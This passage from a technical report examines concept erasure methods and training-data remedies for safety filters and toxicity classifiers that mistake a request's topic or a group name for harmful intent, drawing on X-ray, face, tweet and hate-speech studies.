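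Eid and colleagues used this kind of comparison in an experiment with photographs of faces. An attacker identified gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% achievable from knowing whether the person was smiling. From this they concluded that the representation revealed no more about gender than the task prediction did. The comparison can't establish that, though it may well be true.

Judging by overall leakage would also favour the wrong eraser. The tube was easier to recover from the embedding alone after TC-LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804), because TC-LEACE keeps the link between tube and diagnosis. A safety team that judged topic erasure by whether a probe could still find the topic would reject the conditional method for keeping the link between topic and intent, which it is meant to keep. The team should test topic probes separately on harmless and harmful requests and report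 both results, since an average can hide a leak in one group.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To test whether the results depended on the strength of the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret. The size of β ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was largest for smiling and high cheekbones.

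LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place, measured as the attacker's advantage over 0.5. It hid these attributes mainly from linear classifiers. On new photographs, a linear attacker given only the embedding scored 0.538 to 0.554 on average, but a neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903.

Before the main experiment, the researchers predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear classifier's loss on unequal pairings. The prediction failed on CelebA. The average loss fell from 0.011–0.014 with LEACE to 0.004–0.007 with TC-LEACE, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the 12 tests they ran. Most of the 85 pairs had weak associations, so there was little loss to prevent.

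Among the third of pairs with the strongest associations, whose average β was 0.226, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss. Among the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. This breakdown was descriptive, not a planned test, but it agrees with the algebra and the X-ray results. Conditional erasure is worth using only when the attribute and the task are clearly associated. For a chatbot, how strongly topic and intent are associated depends on who uses it.

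### From X-rays to requests

All of this evidence comes from images. Applying TC-LEACE to language would first require requests labeled for both topic and intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) provides part of this, with generated prompts in groups of three, one benign, one dual-use and one malicious, that share the same underlying task. These groups let an engineer vary intent while holding the topic fixed. But they center on domains of possible harm, so the engineer would still need both benign and harmful requests about ordinary topics for comparison.

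Harmful requests on ordinary topics are likely to be rare, as images with a tube but no pneumothorax were for the hospital. In the invented data, they make up only 30 of 1,000 requests. The direction c₁ depends on the average of their representations, which can have thousands of dimensions in a chat model, so 30 examples may give a poor estimate. An engineer could deliberately collect more of them. Because c₀ and c₁ describe differences within each intent, the share of harmful requests in the sample doesn't have to match real traffic, but the requests within each cell would still have to resemble real ones.

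Editing the representation may also be unnecessary. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a pneumothorax classifier on X-rays where 75% of the sick patients had a tube and 75% of the others didn't. On cases that reversed the pattern (pneumothorax without a tube, and a tube without pneumothorax), its AUROC was 0.23, worse than guessing, because it relied on the tube. Without changing the embedding, they converted each group's final scores to what they would be if the disease were equally common with and without a tube. The AUROC rose to 0.73 on the reversed cases and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases that fit the pattern. The test set had only 100 images, but the result suggests that the representation already contained evidence of the disease.

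For requests, the adjustment would treat a 50% chance of harm on a dangerous topic like a 5% chance on an ordinary one, since each is the average for its topic. The adjustment requires knowing the group of every new case, which is awkward for a hospital that wants to hide the tube. A safety filter has no reason to hide the topic and could get it from a separate classifier. With accurate topic labels and well-calibrated scores, the adjustment would make the same 38 mistakes on the invented requests as TC-LEACE. Because the adjustment deletes nothing, the engineer could still apply a stricter threshold to nerve agents than to shoplifting.

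## Nonlinear erasure and the overlap between toxicity and topic

In the X-ray study, a small neural network could still detect chest tubes after LEACE or TC-LEACE, because both methods only equalise averages. Other researchers have built erasers that aim to prevent nonlinear probes from detecting the unwanted attribute too. These can remove more of that attribute, but if it is associated with something worth keeping, they also have to remove more of that.

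### Why equal averages are not enough

In the earlier example with requests about poison at −1 and +1 and all others at 0, a probe that squared the number could identify the topic because the two groups had different variances, even though their averages were the same. An eraser could equalise variances and covariances too, but that may still not be enough. Suppose a representation has three entries, each 1 or −1, whose product is 1 for dangerous topics and −1 for ordinary ones, and every combination that fits is equally common. The two groups then have the same averages, variances and covariances, yet the product of the three entries identifies the topic perfectly. More generally, Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, proved that a probe that can multiply up to N entries together does no better than a constant guess if every such product has the same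 average in both groups. A neural network can approximate much longer products, so matching a few averages doesn't prevent it from identifying the topic.

Equalising covariances can backfire. Quirke and Belrose's exact method applies a different transformation to each class of image, and the transformation can itself reveal the class. Some networks they trained on the edited images ended with lower error than those trained on the originals. They advise caution with all known methods of this kind.

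MANCE, a method from Avitan and colleagues, trains a neural network as a nonlinear probe to find whatever information remains, then moves each representation a small step to remove what the probe relies on. It retrains the probe every eight rounds, because a new probe can find information that the old one missed. It restricts each step to directions in which nearby unedited representations vary, which is meant to limit damage to other concepts.

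### How much can survive perfect erasure

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much of a representation can survive if no probe of any kind can recover the attribute. They measured information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Let X be the original representation, A the attribute and Z the edited representation. If Z contains no information about A, then

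I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. The right side is the number of bits that somebody who already knows A needs to identify X.

If the four example requests (the dog owner, the plan to kill the dog, the wine stain and the message to the grandmother) are equally common, identifying one takes two bits. Topic accounts for one bit, so at most one bit can survive its erasure. An eraser reaches this limit by merging each request on a dangerous topic with one on an ordinary topic, which it can do in two ways. One way merges the plan to kill the dog with the message to the grandmother, and the dog owner's question with the wine stain, which preserves intent completely. The other merges the plan with the wine stain, and the dog owner's question with the message to the grandmother, which also preserves one bit but makes intent unrecoverable. An eraser can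 therefore keep as much information as the theory allows and still remove the information about intent that a safety filter needs.

Merging also requires the two groups to have matching frequencies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that an edit without randomness reaches the limit only if the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning that they have the same frequencies but for different representations. They assume finitely many possible representations, none of which occurs in both groups.

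The invented set of 1,000 requests fails this test if intent must match, because 50% of the requests on dangerous topics are harmful and only 5% of the others are. A filter that sees only a fully independent representation has to refuse the same share of both groups, which produces the conflict that He and colleagues proved. At best, it refuses 5% of each group and catches all 30 harmful requests on ordinary topics but only 20 of the 200 on dangerous ones. It makes 180 mistakes, even if the original representation showed everyone's intent perfectly. LEACE did less damage in the noiseless example, where it left intent fully readable, because it didn't have to hide topic from nonlinear probes.

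The same limit can be stated in bits. Intent has an entropy of 0.78 bits in these data, and knowing the topic removes 0.21 of them. A representation that carries no information about topic can therefore hold at most 0.57 bits of information about intent.

### Measuring the cost of erasure

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows how this cost builds up. Its nonlinear eraser, Obliviator, is based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance detects only linear relationships between two variables. HSIC sums squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the variables, and with a suitable family of functions it is zero only if they are independent.

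Obliviator trains a small network to lower the HSIC (a measure of statistical dependence) between its output and the attribute, while keeping a high HSIC with the original representation and, if available, the task labels. It then selects functions of the output that carry wanted information and have no covariance with the attribute, and uses them as the input to the next round. Akbari and colleagues measured task accuracy and leakage after each round, so they could see how much accuracy was lost with each further step of erasure.

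One of their tests used tweets labelled with sentiment and race, as in the INLP experiment. The columns give the share of positive tweets that came from the group labelled as Black authors, and the entries give accuracy at predicting sentiment.

| Accuracy at predicting race | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Reduced to 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
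| Reduced to 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Reduced to 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Nearly complete erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment were not associated, and by almost 15 points in the 80% column. The 70% column is closest to the invented requests. Its association β would be 0.4 if positive and negative tweets were equally common, and sentiment accuracy there fell by 11 points. Most of the loss came after race accuracy had fallen to 75%, so an engineer who can accept partial erasure avoids much of it.

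Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the dependence between representation and race. Even a perfect estimate would leave some of the loss. When β is 0.6, as in the last column, a classifier that labels equal shares of both groups' tweets positive can be right about at most 70% of tweets with that skew, however well it detects sentiment.

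They also found that erasure reduces accuracy more in some models than in others. On the biographies from Bias in Bios, Obliviator could erase gender from the representations of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting profession, provided it had the profession labels. The loss was larger with BERT. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. A better model may store topic and intent more separately, which would reduce the avoidable part of the damage. The rest depends on how often people who ask about poison mean harm, which a better model can't change.

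Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of entries from the original representation, so an engineer may be unable to put it back into a running model. Obliviator would work better in a separate filter. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) instead projected representations onto fewer dimensions, and found that the concept became steadily harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions.

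Testing nonlinear erasure is harder than testing linear erasure, because a nonlinear probe can fail to find information that is still present. In one of Akbari and colleagues' trials, neural-network probes did no better than chance on the edited representations, while a support vector machine recovered the attribute with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks did about as well after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which showed that they had failed earlier because they were hard to train. For their main results, the researchers therefore trained ten probes and reported the most accurate.

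### Rebuilding the representation from a code and a label

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler design. They train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. The encoder turns the representation x into a code z of 512 numbers. The decoder receives z together with the label c of the attribute to erase, and has to reproduce x. Training minimises

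reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the label as an input, so the code z doesn't need to contain it, and the HSIC penalty discourages the encoder from including it. Minimizing the reconstruction error encourages the encoder to keep everything else. The code z is the edited representation, and the method needs no labels for the task being preserved.

The guarantee rests on a model of where representations come from. It assumes that the attribute C and everything else, U, together determine the representation X, that different pairs always give different representations, and that U and C are statistically independent. If the decoder then rebuilds X perfectly and the code Z is independent of C, the code satisfies

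I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

This is the most any edit can keep under the limit above, and no probe can recover C from the code. But the theorem describes a network that meets both conditions, and ordinary training on a finite sample may not produce one.

Topic erasure would violate the assumption that U and C are independent, because intent, which belongs to U, is associated with topic, which is C. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when U and C overlap, it is impossible to erase C and preserve U perfectly.

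They tested this case in a simulation. U consisted of three random numbers, and C was a label with four values. They made C depend on the first number and varied the strength of the dependence from 0 (none) to 1 (the number determines the label). At every strength, a probe on the code predicted C with about 25% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. The second and third numbers stayed almost perfectly recoverable. The first became gradually harder to recover as the strength increased, but most of it survived at strengths up to 0.5.

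This is desirable in a general-purpose eraser because only the information that has to be removed is lost. In a safety filter, however, intent would correspond to the first number. The code might keep a request's language, tone and length almost intact but lose some of the information about intent that the filter was built to use. A high overall reconstruction score would therefore be poor evidence that intent was preserved.

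On biographies, the method preserved much more than Obliviator did. With BERT, accuracy at predicting profession was about 80% before erasure. The results below are from the point where gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%, close to the 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender.

| Method | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 61% |
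| Autoencoder, without profession labels | about 74% |

The comparison used the best of five training runs for each method. Simai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reconstruction term. HSIC depends on the scale and shape of the representation, so maximising it does not necessarily preserve the most information. Much of Obliviator's loss was therefore avoidable, which supports Akbari and colleagues' view that measured trade-offs can overstate the real conflict.

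Some dependence on the attribute remained. Simai and colleagues tested for it on the tweets by comparing the HSIC between code and race with its value after randomly shuffling the race labels. For each of two tasks, they ran the test on 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets and 20 of 5,000. The test detected dependence in the unedited representations every time. It never detected dependence in the codes with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it did so in 13 of 20 samples for one task and 10 of 20 for the other, where chance alone would produce about one. The remaining signal is weak, but a filter trained on millions of requests would have far more data for detecting it.

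### Removing toxicity from a language model

Simai and colleagues also tried the method on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, giving it sentence openings to continue. They tried to erase toxicity, a score for offensive language. Half the prompts were toxic, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. To check whether content survived, they grouped the prompts by meaning into 20 clusters and treated these as topics.

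Topic and toxicity overlapped enough that a prompt's topic cluster alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for probes on the model's unedited representations. If an edit kept topic fully readable, toxicity could still be predicted from topic, so Simai and colleagues treat 71.4% as the lowest accuracy a method can reach without destroying content. This limit is rough because a probe identified the topic from the unedited representations only 52% of the time.

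They compared their method with three affine edits, which multiply a representation by a matrix, add a constant, or do both. Mean matching shifts one group's average onto the other's, activation addition adds a fixed vector, and MiMiC matches both averages and covariances. They trained new toxicity probes on the representations after each edit, and again after mathematically reversing it.

| Edit | Toxicity accuracy after the edit | After reversing it |
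|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MiMiC | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Autoencoder replacement | 77.1% | 77.1% (no inverse exists) |

MiMiC's edit cannot delete information, because it is invertible and anyone who knows the formula can run it backwards. Its score in the middle column is the lowest, almost exactly at the supposed limit, but this shows only that MiMiC made toxicity harder for those probes to find. The two simpler edits made toxicity easier to detect, probably because toxic and non-toxic prompts received different shifts and the probes learned to recognise the shift.

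The autoencoder replaces the whole representation with one rebuilt from the 512-number code and a "non-toxic" label. This replacement cannot be inverted, so the score stayed at 77.1%. The original representations had predicted toxicity 15.4 points better than topic alone did, and the replacement removed 9.7 points of that advantage. A stronger probe might still recover more.

Replacement also removed some topic information. A topic probe trained on unedited representations was right 51.97% of the time before the edit and 44.80% after it, compared with 41.72% after MiMiC. When the researchers rebuilt the representations without changing the toxicity label, the probe's accuracy was 49.12%. So about 3 of the 7 points lost came from imperfect reconstruction, and about 4 from changing the label.

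However, the version that erased toxicity could not produce usable text. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the representation without changing the label did similar harm, so reconstruction errors were at fault. To generate text, Simai and colleagues instead kept the original representation and added the difference between the decoder's "non-toxic" and "toxic" outputs. This steering lowered the average toxicity of the continuations from 0.163 to 0.074, with perplexity at 3.81. Tripling the added difference lowered toxicity to 0.018, but perplexity rose to 6.86 and the similarity in meaning between prompt and continuation fell from 0.387 to 0.263. The 77.1% in the table doesn't apply to this gentler edit, so the experiment achieved good erasure with one edit and fluent text with another.

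### The reverse of the proposed edit

This experiment removed toxicity and kept topic, the reverse of removing a dangerous topic and keeping intent. Toxicity also differs from intent. The warm message meant to get a grandmother's password contains no offensive language, and someone can swear while asking about a wine stain.

The overlap does carry over, because when two attributes share information, no edit can delete all the information about one and keep all the information about the other. Each attribute also reveals the same number of bits about the other. An accuracy of 71.4% means that topic reveals at least 0.14 bits about toxicity, so toxicity also reveals at least 0.14 bits about topic.

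But the same loss can matter more for toxicity than for topic. Identifying one of 20 topics takes up to 4.3 bits, while toxicity is a single bit. Deleting the information they share therefore removes a small fraction of the information about topic, but at least 14% of the information about toxicity. Intent is also close to a yes-or-no property, so the modest loss of topic accuracy in this experiment probably understates how much a filter's judgments of intent would suffer if an engineer erased detailed topic information to protect them.

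### Why the edit goes in the final layer

Simai and colleagues edited only the final layer, at the last token, just before the model chooses its next word. They report that later layers partly undo edits made in earlier layers. This happens through attention, which lets each token's representation take in information from earlier tokens. If an engineer erases the topic of poison from the last token's representation at layer 10, the representation of the word "poison" itself is unchanged, so the last token can take in the topic again at layer 11.

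When researchers disable a layer, later layers can also compensate by increasing their contributions, which partly restores the original output. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of edits to models' factual knowledge, recounts earlier evidence of this self-repair. A good erasure score at one layer therefore doesn't establish that the information is missing from later layers.

A separate safety filter avoids the problem because it can work from an edited copy in which nothing later restores the erased topic information. In a chat model, the engineer could edit every token at every layer, as concept scrubbing does with LEACE, but the damage from each edit would accumulate. Editing only the final layer would probably be too late to keep topic out of the model's judgment of intent, because earlier layers would already have used it.

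## Toxicity classifiers that react to the names of groups

An engineer can change the data a model learns from instead of editing what the model has computed. Developers of toxicity classifiers, which score online comments for abuse, tried this after their classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". This is the case from fairness research closest to the safety problem, because the classifier wrongly treats mentioning a subject as expressing an attitude towards it.

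### How the word "gay" became evidence of abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, roughly 58% of comments with the word "gay" were toxic, compared with 9% of the rest. The association β between word and label would be about 0.48, close to the 0.45 in the invented requests.

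The classifier was a neural network that could in principle take context into account. But its training data included so few harmless comments containing the word that treating the word itself as abuse caused few training errors.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues put group names into fixed templates, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. A classifier that judged only the attitude would have the same error rates for every group, so they added up the differences:

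bias = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and FPRₜ is the same rate for sentences that contain the term t.

To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms. They assumed that these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. The additions brought the balance of toxic and harmless text for each term into line with the whole data set, separately for short and long comments. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages added instead.

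Adding the targeted passages, which increased the data by 3.6%, reduced the bias in false positives by 29%, while the random ones slightly increased it. The targeted passages also reduced the bias in missed abuse by 16% and barely changed AUROC on ordinary comments (0.960 before, 0.959 after). Most of the bias remained, however. Templates are also simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments, with crowd workers' labels for the groups they refer to.

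To make harm as rare on dangerous topics as on ordinary ones, an engineer would have to add 3,600 harmless requests about dangerous topics to the invented data. Reweighting needs no new text because it makes some training examples count more than others. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that reweighting reduced bias about as well as methods that change the data. But in the invented data, each harmless request on a dangerous topic would have to count 19 times as much as a harmful one, so 200 texts would have the same total weight as 3,800.

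Reweighting also can't correct a wrong label. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports that classifiers over-flag African American English. One possible cause is that raters misread the dialect. Suppose 20 of 100 comments in the dialect are abusive, but raters mark those 20 and another 20 as toxic. Reweighting can bring the toxic share down from 40% to 20%, but half of what the classifier learns to call toxic is still harmless. Relabelling the 20 misread comments corrects both the share and the examples. A safety filter has the same problem if the people who label requests react to the word "poison".

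### Using hateful words and mentioning them

Group names are neutral words, but people also repeat hateful words to object to them. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes "the vaccine is a plot to alter your DNA" uses those words to make a claim, while someone who replies that "a plot to alter your DNA" is nonsense only mentions them. Counterspeech, which challenges hateful or false statements, often repeats part of what it opposes.

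*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful or false statements paired with replies to them. GPT-4, the best model tested, flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful. Perspective, a moderation tool that many platforms used, flagged 20% of those replies with its toxicity score.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language. When GPT-4 answered wrongly, it flagged 15.8% of the replies as hate speech or misinformation, compared with 4.5% when it answered correctly. Some replies may be harder to read, which would cause both errors. A better test is to teach the model the distinction and see whether the false flags disappear. They wrote a prompt that defined use and mention, stated that mentioning harmful language does not make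 a text harmful, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step.

| GPT-4's task | Counterspeech flagged, before | After | Harmful statements caught, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 8.9% | 1.6% | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 89.6% |

The prompt removed most of the false flags on hate speech and more than half of those on misinformation, but it also lowered detection by about 2.4 points in each task. It did not erase any cues, since GPT-4 still received all the hateful words, along with a rule for interpreting them.

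Before the prompt was added, GPT-4's errors varied with surface features of the replies. It flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people but under 1% of those that defended migrants. It flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, even though quotation marks are the clearest sign of a mention. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people reserve direct quotation for more severe language.

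### What newer models do

GPT-4 and the Wikipedia classifier are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases that includes 421 templates, each repeated with the same wording for seven groups. Averaged over hateful and harmless cases, each model was right at least 95% of the time.

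The original error has mostly gone. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which group members use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such cases for only some groups. When the wording was identical for every group, the gap shrank to 3.6 points. One model, MiniMax, still flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, and some of its explanations mentioned the quotation.

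The larger problem was hate speech that the models missed. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than statements about other groups built from the same templates, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence as hate speech when "trans people" replaced "women". When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gaps fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

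A team that checked only for harmless comments wrongly flagged as toxic would have missed this. The group's name still affects the classification, but now it makes some hostile comments look harmless. Similarly, a safety filter could stop refusing harmless questions about poison and still miss a scam because the request is about a grandmother.

### Matched texts that break the correlation

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text that contained the suspect terms. A more complete remedy uses matched texts, in which a writer changes one attribute and keeps the other the same. The four requests at the beginning of this report include matched pairs for each attribute.

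| What changes | One text | Its match |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, with the topic kept | "Which painkillers are poisonous to dogs?" | "How much painkiller would kill my neighbour's dog?" |
| Topic, with the intent kept | "Which painkillers are poisonous to dogs?" | "How do I get a wine stain out of a shirt?" |

Suppose writers paired each of the 1,000 invented requests with a new one on the same topic but with the opposite intent. The data would contain 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests on dangerous topics, and 600 of each on ordinary ones. β would be 0, so topic alone would no longer help the classifier reduce its training error. The classifier could still represent the topic and use it to interpret the rest of the sentence, which a classifier trained after erasure can't do.

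The matches raise the share of harmful training requests from 23% to half, so the engineer has to recalibrate the scores for real traffic. The classifier also can no longer use topic as evidence, as happens after conditional erasure.

Matched texts also make a stricter test. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built 163 pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, to test detectors of misogyny. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur, but one directs it at a woman and the other condemns the word. A detector that reacted only to the slur would give both sentences the same label, so it would get half of these sentences right but never a whole pair. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 82% of the pairs. A frontier language model labelled everything correctly, but it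 had helped to create the test, so its score is an upper limit.

Badly chosen matches can strengthen the bias they are meant to remove. For *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), Sen, Samory and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on hateful or sexist posts and on versions people had minimally edited to reverse the label. They tested the classifiers on other posts that contained group names or gendered words.

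| Classifier and training data | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, original posts | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech, half edited posts | 43% | 24% |
| Sexism, original posts | 16% | 64% |
| Sexism, with edited posts | 37% | 33% |

The classifiers caught far more abuse but also flagged more harmless posts. Sen and colleagues attribute this to edits of group names and gendered words. If an editor makes a sexist post harmless by replacing "women" with "people", the two versions differ only in that word, so the classifier learns to rely on it. The same would happen if a writer made the request about the neighbour's dog harmless by replacing "kill" with "feed". The edit would remove the topic along with the intent, and the filter would learn to treat the topic as a sign of harm.

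Training on edited data reduced the hate speech classifier's false flags on the HateCheck test from 24% of harmless cases to 8%. The data included many kinds of edit, and Sen and colleagues found that a mixture worked better than edits of group names alone.

### Training on written statements of intent

A classifier can also learn from a description of what the sender wants. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built a data set called AIMS for this purpose. They took prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection, and kept those that an ensemble of classifiers rated as having a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators read each prompt, wrote one sentence about the user's goal, and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. The data set contains 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

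They then trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on five other collections of prompts. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 0.749 |
| The same, trained to write the intent and then the label | 0.792 |
| The same, rewarded for correct labels | 0.818 |
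| The same, rewarded for correct labels and faithful intents | 0.836 |
| Best of six existing safety classifiers | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4, no extra training | 0.815 |

In both rewarded versions, the model wrote 16 answers per prompt, each with some reasoning, a statement of intent and a label, and training reinforced the better answers. In the stronger version, the stated intent also had to match the human-written one, as judged by another language model. Both versions had to state an intent, so the difference of 0.018 between them measures the value of checking that statement and its length, not of writing it.

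Other comparisons give weaker support for using intents. In one, a smaller model was trained to imitate explanations written by a larger one, and including an intent improved results in 9 of 12 combinations of models. In another, Ferrao and colleagues trained the model to prefer the human annotation over a misreading of the intent that led to the wrong label. The version they selected scored 0.812, but the average over ten sets of misreadings was 0.795, barely above the 0.792 before this step.

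Of the five test collections, XSTest and one from OpenAI are the most independent. WildGuardTest comes from the same project as the training prompts, and Ferrao and colleagues used other parts of ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0 to choose among trained versions. Rewarding faithful intents raised F1 from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest and from 0.798 to 0.809 on OpenAI's collection. The XSTest gain is the most relevant evidence because that test was built to catch filters that react to words. But F1 combines false refusals and missed harm into one score, and AIMS has no matched topics, so the experiment can't show how much the classifier still relies on topic.

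A correct statement of intent also does not guarantee a correct label. Ferrao and colleagues examined 71 harmless ToxicChat prompts that the simply trained model flagged and the rewarded model did not. For six of them, the two models described the intent in nearly the same words but gave opposite labels. The simply trained model had apparently described a harmless purpose but based its label on an alarming word. This is another case of information that is present but unused, and it suggests that training has to tie the label to the intent.

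### Topics and groups that the examples leave out

Matched examples cover only the terms that somebody thought to include, such as the 51 group names on Dixon and colleagues' list. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) describes a better test, which uses group names that were absent from training. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy from its remedies, though some made classifiers flag less harmless text but miss more abuse, or the reverse. A safety team could similarly test on whole topics that were absent from training, for example by training on matched requests about poisons and weapons and testing on requests about fraud.

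Listing groups in a prompt can even increase errors for a group left off the list. The definition that Wang and Song added to their prompt does not mention immigration status. Adding it raised Hy4's excess of missed hate against immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the model wrote that immigrants were not on the list. Examples in a prompt don't always help either. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), language models judged whether sentences were hostile to autistic people. The models received 58 examples in which people had marked sentences calling autism a "deficit" or "illness" as hostile, but they still classified such sentences as acceptable. They also flagged "autie" and "aspie" when autistic people used these words about themselves. The models included Llama-3 and Gemma-2, so newer ones may do better.

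### When people disagree about the label

A matched pair needs two labels, and people may dispute either. All four of Wang and Song's models disagreed with HateCheck's label in 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck counts abuse as hate speech only if it targets a protected group. The models applied a broader definition, so more training examples would help only after someone decided which definition to use.

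Yadav and Bhardwaj's main example has a similar weakness. They label "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" as harmless. But the first sentence could be a friend reporting an insult, in which case it also mentions the slur without using it against anyone. The frontier model marked two templates of this kind as borderline. A filter trained on such pairs might block any discussion of abuse that doesn't explicitly condemn it.

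Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts that members of the affected communities had judged, assuming that the author belonged to the group. It compared their judgments with those of eight language models, including GPT-4o and four models built for moderation. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. Another, ShieldGemma, accepts a written policy, to which Chance and Chang added a sentence stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average estimated probability that a post broke the policy then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

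Matched texts can't solve the hardest of these cases, in which identical texts contain a slur that is friendly from one speaker and hostile from another. The same problem arises with the 1,000 users who all ask the same question about household chemicals.

### Whose reading of the intent

The annotators of AIMS inferred each intent from the prompt alone, and 70% of the prompts they read came from the part of WildGuardMix that its creators marked as adversarial, where the wording often disguises the aim. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55 on the same scale, and they disagreed with WildGuardMix's original labels on 28% of prompts. The language model that checked intents during training is another source of error. Its decisions matched an expert's on 74% of a sample, while a second person's matched on 80%.

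Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous prompts. But a classifier rewarded for matching the written intents will also learn any undue suspicion the annotators had of dangerous topics. High agreement wouldn't rule this out, because annotators can share a prejudice. Matched requests, which differ only in topic, could reveal it. If annotators rate the harm of two such requests differently when both are equally dangerous to answer, their intent labels partly reflect the topic.

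## Probes for malicious requests that respond to wording

Engineers usually use a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests to check whether an eraser has kept a model's information about intent. But the two sets may also differ in phrasing or topic, and the probe may have learned that difference instead. An eraser fitted to preserve the probe's direction would then preserve the wrong information, and a safety filter built on the probe would classify requests by phrasing or topic rather than intent.

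### How the probes failed

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine trained to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using the last layer's representation of each prompt's last token. The malicious prompts came from seven public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The benign ones came from four, including Alpaca and Dolly, which contain ordinary instructions.

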